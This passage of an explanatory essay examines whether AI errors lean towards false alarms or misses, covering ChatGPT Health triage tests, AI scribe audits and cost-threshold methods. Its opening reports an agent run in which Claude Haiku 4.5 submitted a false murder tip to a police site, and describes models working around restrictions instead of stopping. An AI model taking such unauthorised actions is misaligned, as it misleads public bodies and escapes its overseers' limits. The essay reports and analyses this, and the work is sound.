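An AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write, can send what it invents to other people. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

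Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to what it calls persistence, where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That might explain why a model submits a form when it should not, but not why this form was about a murder. It was about a murder because the site collects tips about murders and visitors have few other tasks to perform there, so even a model with no preference for dramatic events could have invented a tip. On a library's website, the same instruction might have produced a false request for a book.

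The same report described another incident, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Fortune* gave that incident one sentence and spent most of the article on the murder tip, though both involved unwanted submissions to public bodies.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

A medical adviser can also err by sounding too reassuring. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, with 16 versions of each. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, ranging from monitoring at home to going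 to an emergency department.

Half the cases had a single correct level of care. Of the 64 responses to emergencies in this group, 33 (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. That was the study's most widely reported result, but ChatGPT Health erred more often with patients who could stay at home, recommending too much care in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level.

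| Correct level | Responses | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 83 (65%) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 9 (7%) |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 37 (23%) |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 33 (52%) |

Errors at the lowest level can only be too urgent, and errors at the highest can only be too mild. Even if all 46 errors on the two middle levels were too mild, errors that were too urgent would still outnumber those that were too mild, by 83 to 79. The results therefore don't show that ChatGPT Health leaned towards reassurance overall, though it did miss many emergencies, which can do much more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

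Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health favoured the middle levels, perhaps because extreme cases are scarce in its training data. This fits the table, but not their additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 responses, so it did not generally avoid the top level. The emergencies it missed were different because the danger lay in how the condition might develop. In one asthma case, it noted a warning sign in the patient's blood test but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

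In the other half of the cases, doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable. ChatGPT Health chose the milder one 61% of the time, and 73% of the time when the choice was between an appointment within two days and an emergency department. This is better evidence of a lean towards reassurance, because the model could have chosen either level. But the milder choices were not errors, because both levels were acceptable.

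The model overstated the urgency of minor illness less often when it had more information. For patients who could stay at home, it chose the right level of care 95% of the time when the cases included test results and vital signs, compared with 34% when they contained only symptoms and history. Without test results, it often advised patients with a sore throat to see a doctor to check for a bacterial infection. A cautious threshold would produce this pattern, since there is less reason to recommend a visit once a serious condition has been ruled out. For emergencies, misses rose from 15 of 32 responses to 18 when test results were included, a difference that could easily be chance.

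The 52% figure comes from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of all 60 cases through six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models' answers were too mild 17% of the time with the original prompt. This rose to 50% when the prompt sounded more like a patient and let the models answer freely, but fell to 21% when the patient-style prompt made them choose a single letter.

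Every free-text answer that counted as a miss still advised care within 48 hours, and many told the patient to go to an emergency department if a home test was abnormal or a symptom worsened. The scoring counted only the main recommendation in these conditional plans. Across all 60 cases, the two judges together gave free-text answers 170 "too urgent" labels and 137 "too mild" labels, a net lean of only 0.11 towards urgency. The models tended to be too mild on the four emergency cases, but how much depended on the answer format, as it did in Linzmayer and colleagues' triage tests.

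Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results can't overturn the original finding. Their reviewing doctor also disagreed that the asthma cases required an emergency department. If that doctor is right, most of the 33 misses were correct advice. Testing more models can't resolve this dispute about the reference standard.

Studies of other AI triage tools also found errors in both directions. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that tools gave advice that was too mild in 2% to 17% of assessments and too urgent in 8% to 29%. In one of the studies, the advice was too mild slightly more often than it was too urgent (14 of 126 assessments compared with 10). The tools and definitions varied, so these ranges are weak evidence about language models in particular.

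### Errors in medical notes

Audits of medical notes come closer to the ordinary use of deployed systems, and some grade every error by severity. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes a note for the patient's record. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven commercial scribes the same recordings of eight consultations performed by actors. Four doctors then graded each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). The last column below combines the first two to give the expected number of serious errors of each type among 1,000 errors.

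| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share graded 4 or higher | Serious errors per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | 44 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% | 15 |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% | 15 |

A hallucination was more than three times as likely to be serious as an omission, but omissions were so common that they accounted for most of the serious errors. An audit that looked only for invented content would therefore miss most of them. More than 80% of hallucinations received a grade below 4, so a list of serious hallucinations would give a poor idea of the typical one.

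The grades measure the possible consequences for the patient, not how alarming the note sounds. Draper and colleagues give one example of a hallucination in which a note recorded "no chest pain" after a consultation that never mentioned chest pain. This could be dangerous because it is reassuring. Other scribes invented diagnoses or recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. In the consultation about prostate problems, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis the doctor had not given, typically benign prostatic hyperplasia, a common non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate. This is close to a benign default, since the scribes could have added cancer instead.

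To measure direction, the doctors would also have to record whether each error made the patient seem more or less ill. They should include omissions, because leaving out a symptom usually makes a patient seem healthier, while leaving out that a symptom has gone away usually makes them seem more ill.

Other audits also found that omissions are more common than inventions, but their findings differ on how serious the inventions are. Omissions made up 76% of errors in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, which tested five scribes on simulated visits. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment.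 By contrast, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 real visits had a low potential for harm on average. The studies used different systems and definitions of harm, so their results don't show that some systems make more serious inventions than others.

### Why collections of incidents overstate drama

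Reporting bias distorts the public record of chatbot errors. A false murder accusation can lead to a legal complaint and articles around the world, but hardly anyone reports that a chatbot gave them the wrong job title. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 errors about people, of which 100 are false accusations and 9,900 are dull. If one in ten false accusations and one in a thousand dull errors become public, people will hear about roughly ten of each. False accusations will then make up about half of the known errors, but only 1% of all errors.

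Dull errors are also harder to notice. A reader who sees "blood-soaked stroller" in a story about rescuing a cat will probably check the recording, whereas "thank you" at the end of a transcript looks like something the speaker said. A benign default is usually plausible, so even careful users may never find out that the system invented it.

Reassuring errors can be hidden for similar reasons. Missing the dull errors makes the remaining ones look too severe, but missing the reassuring ones matters more for measuring direction because it can make a balanced system appear to lean towards alarm. Someone who is falsely accused knows at once that the accusation is false, but a patient whose note wrongly says "no chest pain" may never read it, and a doctor may have no reason to question it unless the patient becomes seriously ill.

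Research papers, like news reports, can overrepresent harmful inventions. Koenecke and colleagues illustrate each of nine kinds of harm with two examples, so harmful inventions fill their main table even though 62% of the transcripts with invented text contained none of those harms. A researcher could also make failures look negligible or routine through the choice of recordings, without changing the model. When Zolkepli searched seven collections of audio for obvious inventions or repetitions, the share of clips that had them ranged from 0.01% for carefully selected speech to 54.7% for noisy YouTube audio.

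Checking every output in a fixed sample avoids most of these problems. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared 2,160 items recorded by a scribe with a human reference and found 46 errors, including 36 items with incorrect content. Nine of those were wrong dates of birth, eight were errors in the strength or form of a medicine, and one was a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. A hospital's incident reports might include only the allergy error, and only if the patient was served prawns.

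## Tests of how models weigh false alarms against misses

A model's decisions alone can't show whether it overestimates the chance of an emergency or treats missing one as far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking the model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another.

### Working out costs from choices

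Suppose a model states a probability of serious illness for several hundred patients and, in separate conversations, decides whether to raise the alarm about each one. If it does so whenever its stated probability is above a threshold *t*, the threshold formula also works in reverse and gives the costs that would justify its choices:

c_miss / c_FA = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

A model's implied cost ratio is the relative weighting of misses and false alarms that best explains its choices, given its stated beliefs. A threshold of 0.20, for example, gives a ratio of 4. The ratio summarises behaviour and doesn't show that the model calculates this weighting internally.

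The two models that earlier made the same choice for every patient have different thresholds when measured on their own stated probabilities. The model that weighs misses more heavily has a threshold of 0.091, which implies that it weighs a miss 10 times as heavily as a false alarm. The model that overstates the odds has a threshold of 0.50, which implies that it weighs the two errors equally.

More generally, if a model's stated odds are *k* times the true odds and its implied cost ratio is *R*, it raises the alarm when the true odds are better than 1 to *kR*. The factor *k* measures how much the model's beliefs contribute to the lean, and *R* measures how much its weighing of the two errors contributes. For both example models, *kR* is 10.

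### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this method to four yes-or-no medical questions. Two used real data. The first asked whether a patient had structural heart disease, using hospital heart records, and the second asked whether a patient had diabetes, using a US health survey. The remaining two questions asked whether a child had a fever and whether a crying infant had colic, using cases drawn from probability models that clinicians had specified. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

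One prompt asked for the probability of the condition. Another asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. A model could therefore say that the condition was present, say that it was absent, or defer. If *p* is the stated probability, the expected costs are:

- present: (1 − *p*) × c_FA
- absent: *p* × c_miss
- defer: c_defer

Real choices don't follow a sharp threshold, so the method assumes that the chance of each action is proportional to e^(−expected cost). It then finds the costs that make the model's actual choices most probable. For example, if a patient has a *p* of 0.10 and a false alarm costs 1, a miss 10 and a deferral 0.5, the expected costs are 0.9 for saying "present", 1.0 for saying "absent" and 0.5 for deferring. The predicted rates are then 29%, 27% and 44%. Multiplying all three costs by ten raises the deferral rate to 98%. Only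 the ratios between the costs therefore reflect the model's priorities, because their overall size reflects how consistent its choices are.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model how much weight false alarms should get relative to misses. The table shows how often the model's action was the best one under different weightings.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Costs fitted when the prompt included its own probability |
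|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

All the models stated a higher weight on misses, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. Their stated weights would therefore lead someone to expect more false alarms than their choices produce. This doesn't necessarily mean they described their own priorities inaccurately, because they were asked what the weights *should* be in a system for supporting doctors' decisions, and a recommendation can be more cautious than the recommender's own choices.

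The fitted costs describe the choices much better, but this is partly because the models almost always deferred in several of the tests. Deferring has the lowest expected cost whenever *p* lies between c_defer/c_miss and 1 − c_defer/c_FA, and this range expands to cover every patient as the cost of deferring approaches zero. Fitted costs will therefore perfectly match the choices of a model that always defers, even though those choices contain almost no information about how it weighs misses against false alarms.

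The models made more decisions when the prompt included a probability, even one they had stated themselves. Yamin and colleagues conclude that making uncertainty explicit changes a model's priorities. But the prompts also differed in the sample reply they included to show the format. The sample reply said that the model could not decide in the basic prompt, and that it could in the prompts with a probability. Models often copy examples, so the sample may have caused some of the deferrals. Repeating the test with the two sample replies swapped would show whether it did.

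### Telling a model what mistakes cost

If a model bases its choices on the penalties for different outcomes, stating new penalties in the prompt should change those choices. Yamin and colleagues gave the models several sets of penalties and re-estimated the ratios implied by their choices. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of these reversals. The models got the balance between misses and false alarms wrong more often than the penalty for deferring.

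Yamin and colleagues then tested whether treating beliefs and costs separately could predict how much a new prompt would help. They calculated how much each model would improve if it adopted the stated costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs refitted to the models' choices under the new prompt, but some of that agreement was automatic because the improvements were measured from the same choices.

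The effect of changing a model's belief was harder to predict. When the researchers gave the models the correct probability, the predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26. The correct number also changed the models' implied costs, and the correlation was 0.75 once the predictions included that change. The caution about refitted costs and the problem with the sample replies apply here too. Still, correcting a model's estimate of a risk may not correct its decisions in the way the threshold formula predicts.

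### Whether the stated probability is the real belief

The main objection to this method is that a model's stated probability may have little connection to whatever drives its decision. Suppose the odds a model states are twice the odds it acts on. Its implied cost ratio, *R*, will then be half what it should be, and *k*, the apparent exaggeration in its beliefs, will be twice what it should be. Because the product *kR* stays the same, the method would still measure the total lean correctly, but it would attribute to beliefs an effect that costs had caused.

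Yamin and colleagues ran several checks on their estimates. Adding random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the main cost ratios by 1% to 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed them by less than 2%. They also asked for the probabilities in a prompt that listed the costs, which should not affect a model's beliefs. This moved Llama's ratio of misses to false alarms by a median of 0.59, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the other models, so Llama's stated probabilities are the least trustworthy. None of these checks would detect a model that always doubled the odds, because the distortion would be the same every time.

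*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a companion paper by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), tests the link between stated probabilities and choices on the same four tasks and models. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about a diagnosis, the model's choice should add no information. Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 20 of those 50 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50, the choices reflect information that the stated probability left out.

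All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but by different amounts. Knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, the uncertainty range around that average included zero.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rose. Choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, and the results in six more were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

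Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it states. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. A model that always doubled the odds could also pass, because doubling loses no information and keeps the patients in the same order. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly argues that coherence, the requirement that a model's probabilities for related statements fit together, is too weak on its own to identify a belief. For the stronger models, stated probabilities are therefore useful evidence about what drives a decision, but they can't show exactly how much of a lean toward one kind of error comes from the model's beliefs and how much from the way it weighs false alarms against misses.

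### The mirror test

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to rely on the probability it gives in its answer. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 on 768 patient records from a public diabetes dataset, which included details such as age, blood glucose and body mass index. The models had to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW.

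The prompts used 11 cost ratios. A miss could be 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the reverse, or equally costly. Each ratio came in three wordings. The original compared the "cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive. In the first paraphrase, missing a patient was so many times "as costly" as flagging one unnecessarily, and in the second, a missed diagnosis was so many times "more serious" than an unnecessary alert.

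If a model takes the costs of errors into account, raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 should make it more likely to answer HIGH, and raising the cost of a false alarm by the same amount should make it less likely. Liu and colleagues call this the mirror test. A model passed with a given wording if its answers moved the right way for most patients in both cases. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of HIGH for four of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

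| Model and wording | Miss becomes more costly (should rise) | False alarm becomes more costly (should fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "more serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 |

Only the first two passed. Qwen-2.5-7B moved towards HIGH by the same amount whichever mistake the larger number described, as if it were reacting to the number alone. Most of the other failures were similar. But with the "more serious" wording, Qwen-2.5-32B became *less* likely to answer HIGH for nearly every patient when a missed diagnosis went from twice to 20 times as serious.

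The count of two depends partly on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared ratios of 2 and 10, Llama-3.1-70B also responded correctly to both paraphrases. But the two smaller models never moved in opposite directions with the original wording, and a model that can weigh how bad each error is should do so however the prompt is phrased.

The internal activity of all four models indicated which mistake was more serious. Liu and colleagues found this by averaging each model's activity over prompts that made misses more serious, doing the same for prompts that made false alarms more serious, and using the difference to classify new cases. The method worked in later layers, where the answer takes shape, as well as in early layers, which mainly process the wording. Success in the early layers alone would show little more than that the prompts differed. The patient's risk could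 also be read from the models' activity, about as accurately as conventional statistical classifiers can predict it from the same data.

The models seemed to lack a way to combine the size of a cost with its direction. Liu and colleagues found the internal pattern that distinguished "20 times" from "2 times" when misses were more costly, then applied it to prompts in which false alarms were more costly. If a model had combined the two, the pattern should have reversed there, but it did not reverse in any of the models. These are correlations, so they can't prove which internal activity produced the answers. To prove that, the researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the answers changed.

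### Sensitivity and criterion

Liu and colleagues also ran the models with no costs in the prompt, and all four leaned towards HIGH. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can describe such a lean without any stated probabilities. It assumes that the strength of evidence for disease varies between patients, following one bell curve for the ill and another of equal width for the healthy. It also assumes that the model raises the alarm when the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold.

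Two measures describe the result. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A negative criterion means that the model raises the alarm on weak evidence. Both come from the hit rate *H*, the share of ill patients the model flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of healthy patients it flags:

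d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2,

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

Llama-3.1-8B had a hit rate of 0.88 and a false-alarm rate of 0.51. The corresponding *z* values are 1.175 and 0.025, so d′ is 1.15 and *c* is −0.60. The same calculation gives the following results for the other models.

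| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.47 | −1.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1.34 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.40 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.15 | −0.60 |

The models differ more in how readily they flag patients (criterion) than in how well they distinguish sick patients from healthy ones (sensitivity). Qwen-2.5-7B catches the most cases largely because it flags almost everyone, including 72% of the healthy patients.

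Unlike the net lean, the criterion doesn't depend on what share of patients are ill. Llama-3.1-8B's rates give a criterion of −0.60 whatever the share. If 10% of patients were ill, the same rates would give a net lean of 0.95 towards alarm. If 90% were ill, the net lean would be −0.36, because there would be few healthy patients to flag.

However, the criterion can't separate how common a model expects the illness to be from how bad it considers each error. At Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off, the evidence is e^(*c*d′), or 0.50, times as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one. That cut-off is right both for a model that expects half its patients to be ill and treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and for one that expects one patient in ten to be ill and treats a miss as 18 times as bad. To tell which description fits, researchers would need the model's estimate of how common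 the illness is, or a test that changes how bad each error is.

When Liu and colleagues told the models that a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the typical answer moved towards LOW in every model, as one would expect if the models treat misses as worse by default. But merely mentioning false alarms might have had the same effect, and that explanation is hard to rule out because most of the combinations failed the mirror test.

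### Triage with newer models

The models in Liu and colleagues' study were old by 2026 and answered without reasoning. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT Health. They reduced the four levels of urgency to a single question, whether the patient should go to an emergency department now. Their main analysis used 576 versions of the cases, 64 of them emergencies.

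ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of about +0.67, which is a clear lean towards misses. But because eight in nine patients did not have an emergency, it made roughly 50 false alarms and only 33 misses, a net lean of about 0.2 towards alarm. Scoring only whether it sent patients to an emergency department also leaves out many of its errors on minor illness. For example, sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor's surgery counts as correct.

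When the prompt stated no costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital. Across the study's 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, the implied cost ratios put moderate to strong weight on misses. This is some of the best evidence that costs contribute to false alarms in medical advice, because the researchers compared each model's decisions with its own probabilities.

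The wording of the probability question weakens that evidence a little, because it asked how likely the patient was to "genuinely need" emergency care, and need is partly a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. A cautious doctor might say that a patient with a 10% chance of meningitis certainly needs to go to hospital. If a model answers the same way, some of its caution will appear in its stated probability, and its implied cost ratio will be too low. Asking for the probability of meningitis itself would avoid this.

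Yamin and colleagues also told the models how bad a false alarm was relative to a miss, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed these ratios closely over most of the range. The Claude models shifted in the right direction but by less than the ratios required. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios without reasoning, though GPT-5.4 followed them well even with very little reasoning.

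Reasoning and general ability therefore seem to help, which may explain why Liu and colleagues' models did so badly. The task was also easier in that the prompt told the models to minimise expected cost and did not let them defer. GPT-5 had given less reliable results in the earlier study, where it could defer. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) explores training as another possible remedy.

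ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They attribute much of ChatGPT Health's failure to an unstated preference for avoiding referrals, but its misses probably had more than one cause. Lowering the threshold for referral alone should have raised false alarms as well as hits, so GPT-5-mini must also have distinguished emergencies from other cases better. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed, and they could not examine the product's hidden instructions.

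### From choosing an answer to inventing one

All these tests gave the model a short list of answers, but fabrication usually happens in open text, where the model has to come up with the possible answers itself.

For one-word answers, the choice model has exactly the same mathematical form as a language model's rule for picking its next token, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The language model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). If the token is "A" or "B", the difference between the scores measures how strongly the model favours one option. The match doesn't show that the scores come from weighing how bad each kind of error would be. It is also no longer exact when the model reasons at length before answering, because the answer then depends on everything it has just written.

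Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between investments with different risks and returns. The models ranked the investments consistently and nearly always preferred one that was better in every respect. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This rarely reversed a strong preference, so it affected choices mainly when the options were close.

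Estimates of how a model weighs false alarms against misses depend on borderline cases. In a diagnosis test, these cases show how likely illness must be before the model calls a patient ill. A patient with a 99% chance of illness reveals little about that threshold. If the order of the answers can change the model's decisions about borderline patients, it can also change the estimate. Researchers can reduce the problem by reversing the order for half the cases.

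Open text raises problems that reordering can't solve. A model choosing from a list has only one ordinary alternative to the serious answer, but a model writing a biography can pick from many ordinary jobs. A list can also include an option to defer, which some models chose almost every time, while a request for a biography offers no obvious way to decline. In Linzmayer and colleagues' triage tests, switching to free replies also changed the direction of errors on the same cases.

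Multiple-choice tests can therefore show that a model is able to consider how bad each mistake is, but not that this affects what it invents. A direct test would tell the model how bad each mistake is and then ask for open text. A researcher could say that falsely reporting a suspension is 100 times as bad as leaving out a real one, so the model should report a suspension only if its probability is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With no evidence about the accountant's missing years, the model should never mention a suspension, either in a yes-or-no answer or in a biography. If its yes-or-no answers followed the instruction but its biographies still included suspensions, something other than weighing the two mistakes would have to be causing them, such as the stories in its training text. The test would also need a version that described the two mistakes as equally bad, because any mention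 of suspensions in the prompt could change how often the model writes about them.

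## Attempts to change the direction of errors

Changing one part of a system can change the direction of its errors even if that part didn't cause the original direction. For example, a developer can offset an alarmist prior by raising the threshold for an alarm. The most informative experiments therefore change a suspected cause, such as the training data, and record how the direction of the errors changes. But most attempts to reduce fabrication record only how many errors remain.

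### Moving the threshold

The simplest intervention leaves the model unchanged and uses separate software to raise an alarm when the model's score for a case is above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients receive calibrated scores, so that 10% of the patients with a score of 0.10 are seriously ill, and likewise for other scores.

| Score | Patients | Seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 6 |
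| 0.10 | 250 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 |

The next table shows the errors at the thresholds that suit three different views of how bad a miss is.

| Badness of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 10 | 71 | −0.75 |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 70 | 31 | +0.39 |
| 10 times | 0.091 | 295 | 6 | +0.96 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.091 prevents 65 misses and adds 285 false alarms. The errors shift from mostly misses to almost all false alarms, although the scores stay the same. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 10, the total harm falls from 720 to 355. If both count as 1, it rises from 81 to 301.

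This works as planned only if the scores are calibrated. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested nine scoring models on six datasets, in tasks such as deciding whether to block a harmful message. It set limits of 5% to 50% on the share of harmful messages among those allowed. With calibrated scores, a system could meet a 15% limit by allowing only messages that score below 0.15.

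In practice, this simple rule exceeded the limit in 42% of the measurable settings. The scores were wrong in both directions. With a limit of 15%, one model allowed only 69% of the harmless messages in one dataset, and 3% of what it allowed was harmful, so its threshold was needlessly strict. On another dataset, 61% of what a different model allowed was harmful.

Messoudi and Mansar then chose thresholds with a statistical procedure called Learn Then Test, which uses examples with known answers. It accepts a threshold only if the harmful share below it is so low that a system over the limit would rarely produce that share by chance. The accepted thresholds exceeded the limit in only 7.8% of the measured settings. But in 129 of 282 settings the procedure accepted no threshold, and the system had to fall back on its cautious option, such as blocking every message, which would make all its errors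 false alarms.

Strict limits also require a lot of data. At the error level that Messoudi and Mansar used, a 5% limit requires at least 45 known examples below the threshold, none of them harmful. By the same formula, a hospital that wanted emergencies in fewer than 1% of the patients it sent home would need at least 230 such patients, none of whom had an emergency.

Yamin and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for emergency triage. Doctors label a sample of local cases and decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and software finds the threshold that would have done the least harm. The procedure works even if the model's probabilities are too high or too low, as long as the model ranks patients well. In their tests, models gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time, although most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

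They chose the best thresholds using the same cases they used to measure performance, so results on new patients would probably be worse. Success also wouldn't show whether distorted beliefs or unsuitable costs had caused the original errors, which is also true of the thresholds Elkan suggested finding by trial.

### Training a model to act on its own beliefs

Stating error penalties in the prompt can move a model's threshold without outside software, but small models often apply the penalties badly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested whether fine-tuning could correct this problem in six models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters.

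The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. The researchers first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and averaged its five answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts along with the cost of each mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs, which produced thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and presented each pair in eight ways, for example as insurance, a bet or a choice about whether to intervene.

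The training examples paired the model's original probability with the action that had the lower expected loss under that probability. They never included the real outcome, so the training taught the models to act consistently with their probabilities without making those probabilities more accurate.

Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' short-answer decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Mentioning costs also changed the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond the variation expected from sampling. After the models were trained on short answers, this shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and all six made fewer contradictory decisions. Training them to write out the calculation first worked even better, and three of the six then made contradictory decisions in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings.

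The decision skills transferred well to new subjects but less well to new framings. In five domains left out of training, the rate of contradictory short-answer decisions was within 3 percentage points of that in familiar domains for five of the models, and lower for the sixth. When training had excluded a whole type of framing, such as bets and trades, the short-answer models still gave contradictory decisions in 16% to 43% of cases. New framings barely affected stated probabilities, but these shifted two to three times as much in new domains as in familiar ones.

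The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long an intervention takes. The correct response was to say which cost was missing and make no decision. Untrained models giving short answers identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five. But the newly trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases that included both. Using one model to check for missing costs and another to make the decisions gave the best overall results for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly.

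These figures measure how often or how far the models went wrong, but not in which direction. Recording whether each shift in a model's stated dropout risk was up or down would show whether the stakes systematically distorted its estimates. If they did, the stated risk would rise when missing a dropout was the worse error and fall when giving unnecessary support was worse. Shifts unrelated to the stakes would mean that the model was simply inconsistent.

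The training also does not correct an alarmist prior. A model that overstates the odds of illness tenfold would learn to keep overstating them and to act on its stated odds, so it would still raise too many false alarms.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Another approach trains a model with the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, in which a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that the size of the penalty for a wrong answer again determines how confident the model should be before it answers.

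In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues show how much the reward for abstaining matters. They trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. Both copies gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. The first copy also lost 3 points for abstaining, while the second lost none.

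If a model knows nothing about a question, a random guess earns on average

(0.25 × 2) − (0.75 × 3) = −1.75.

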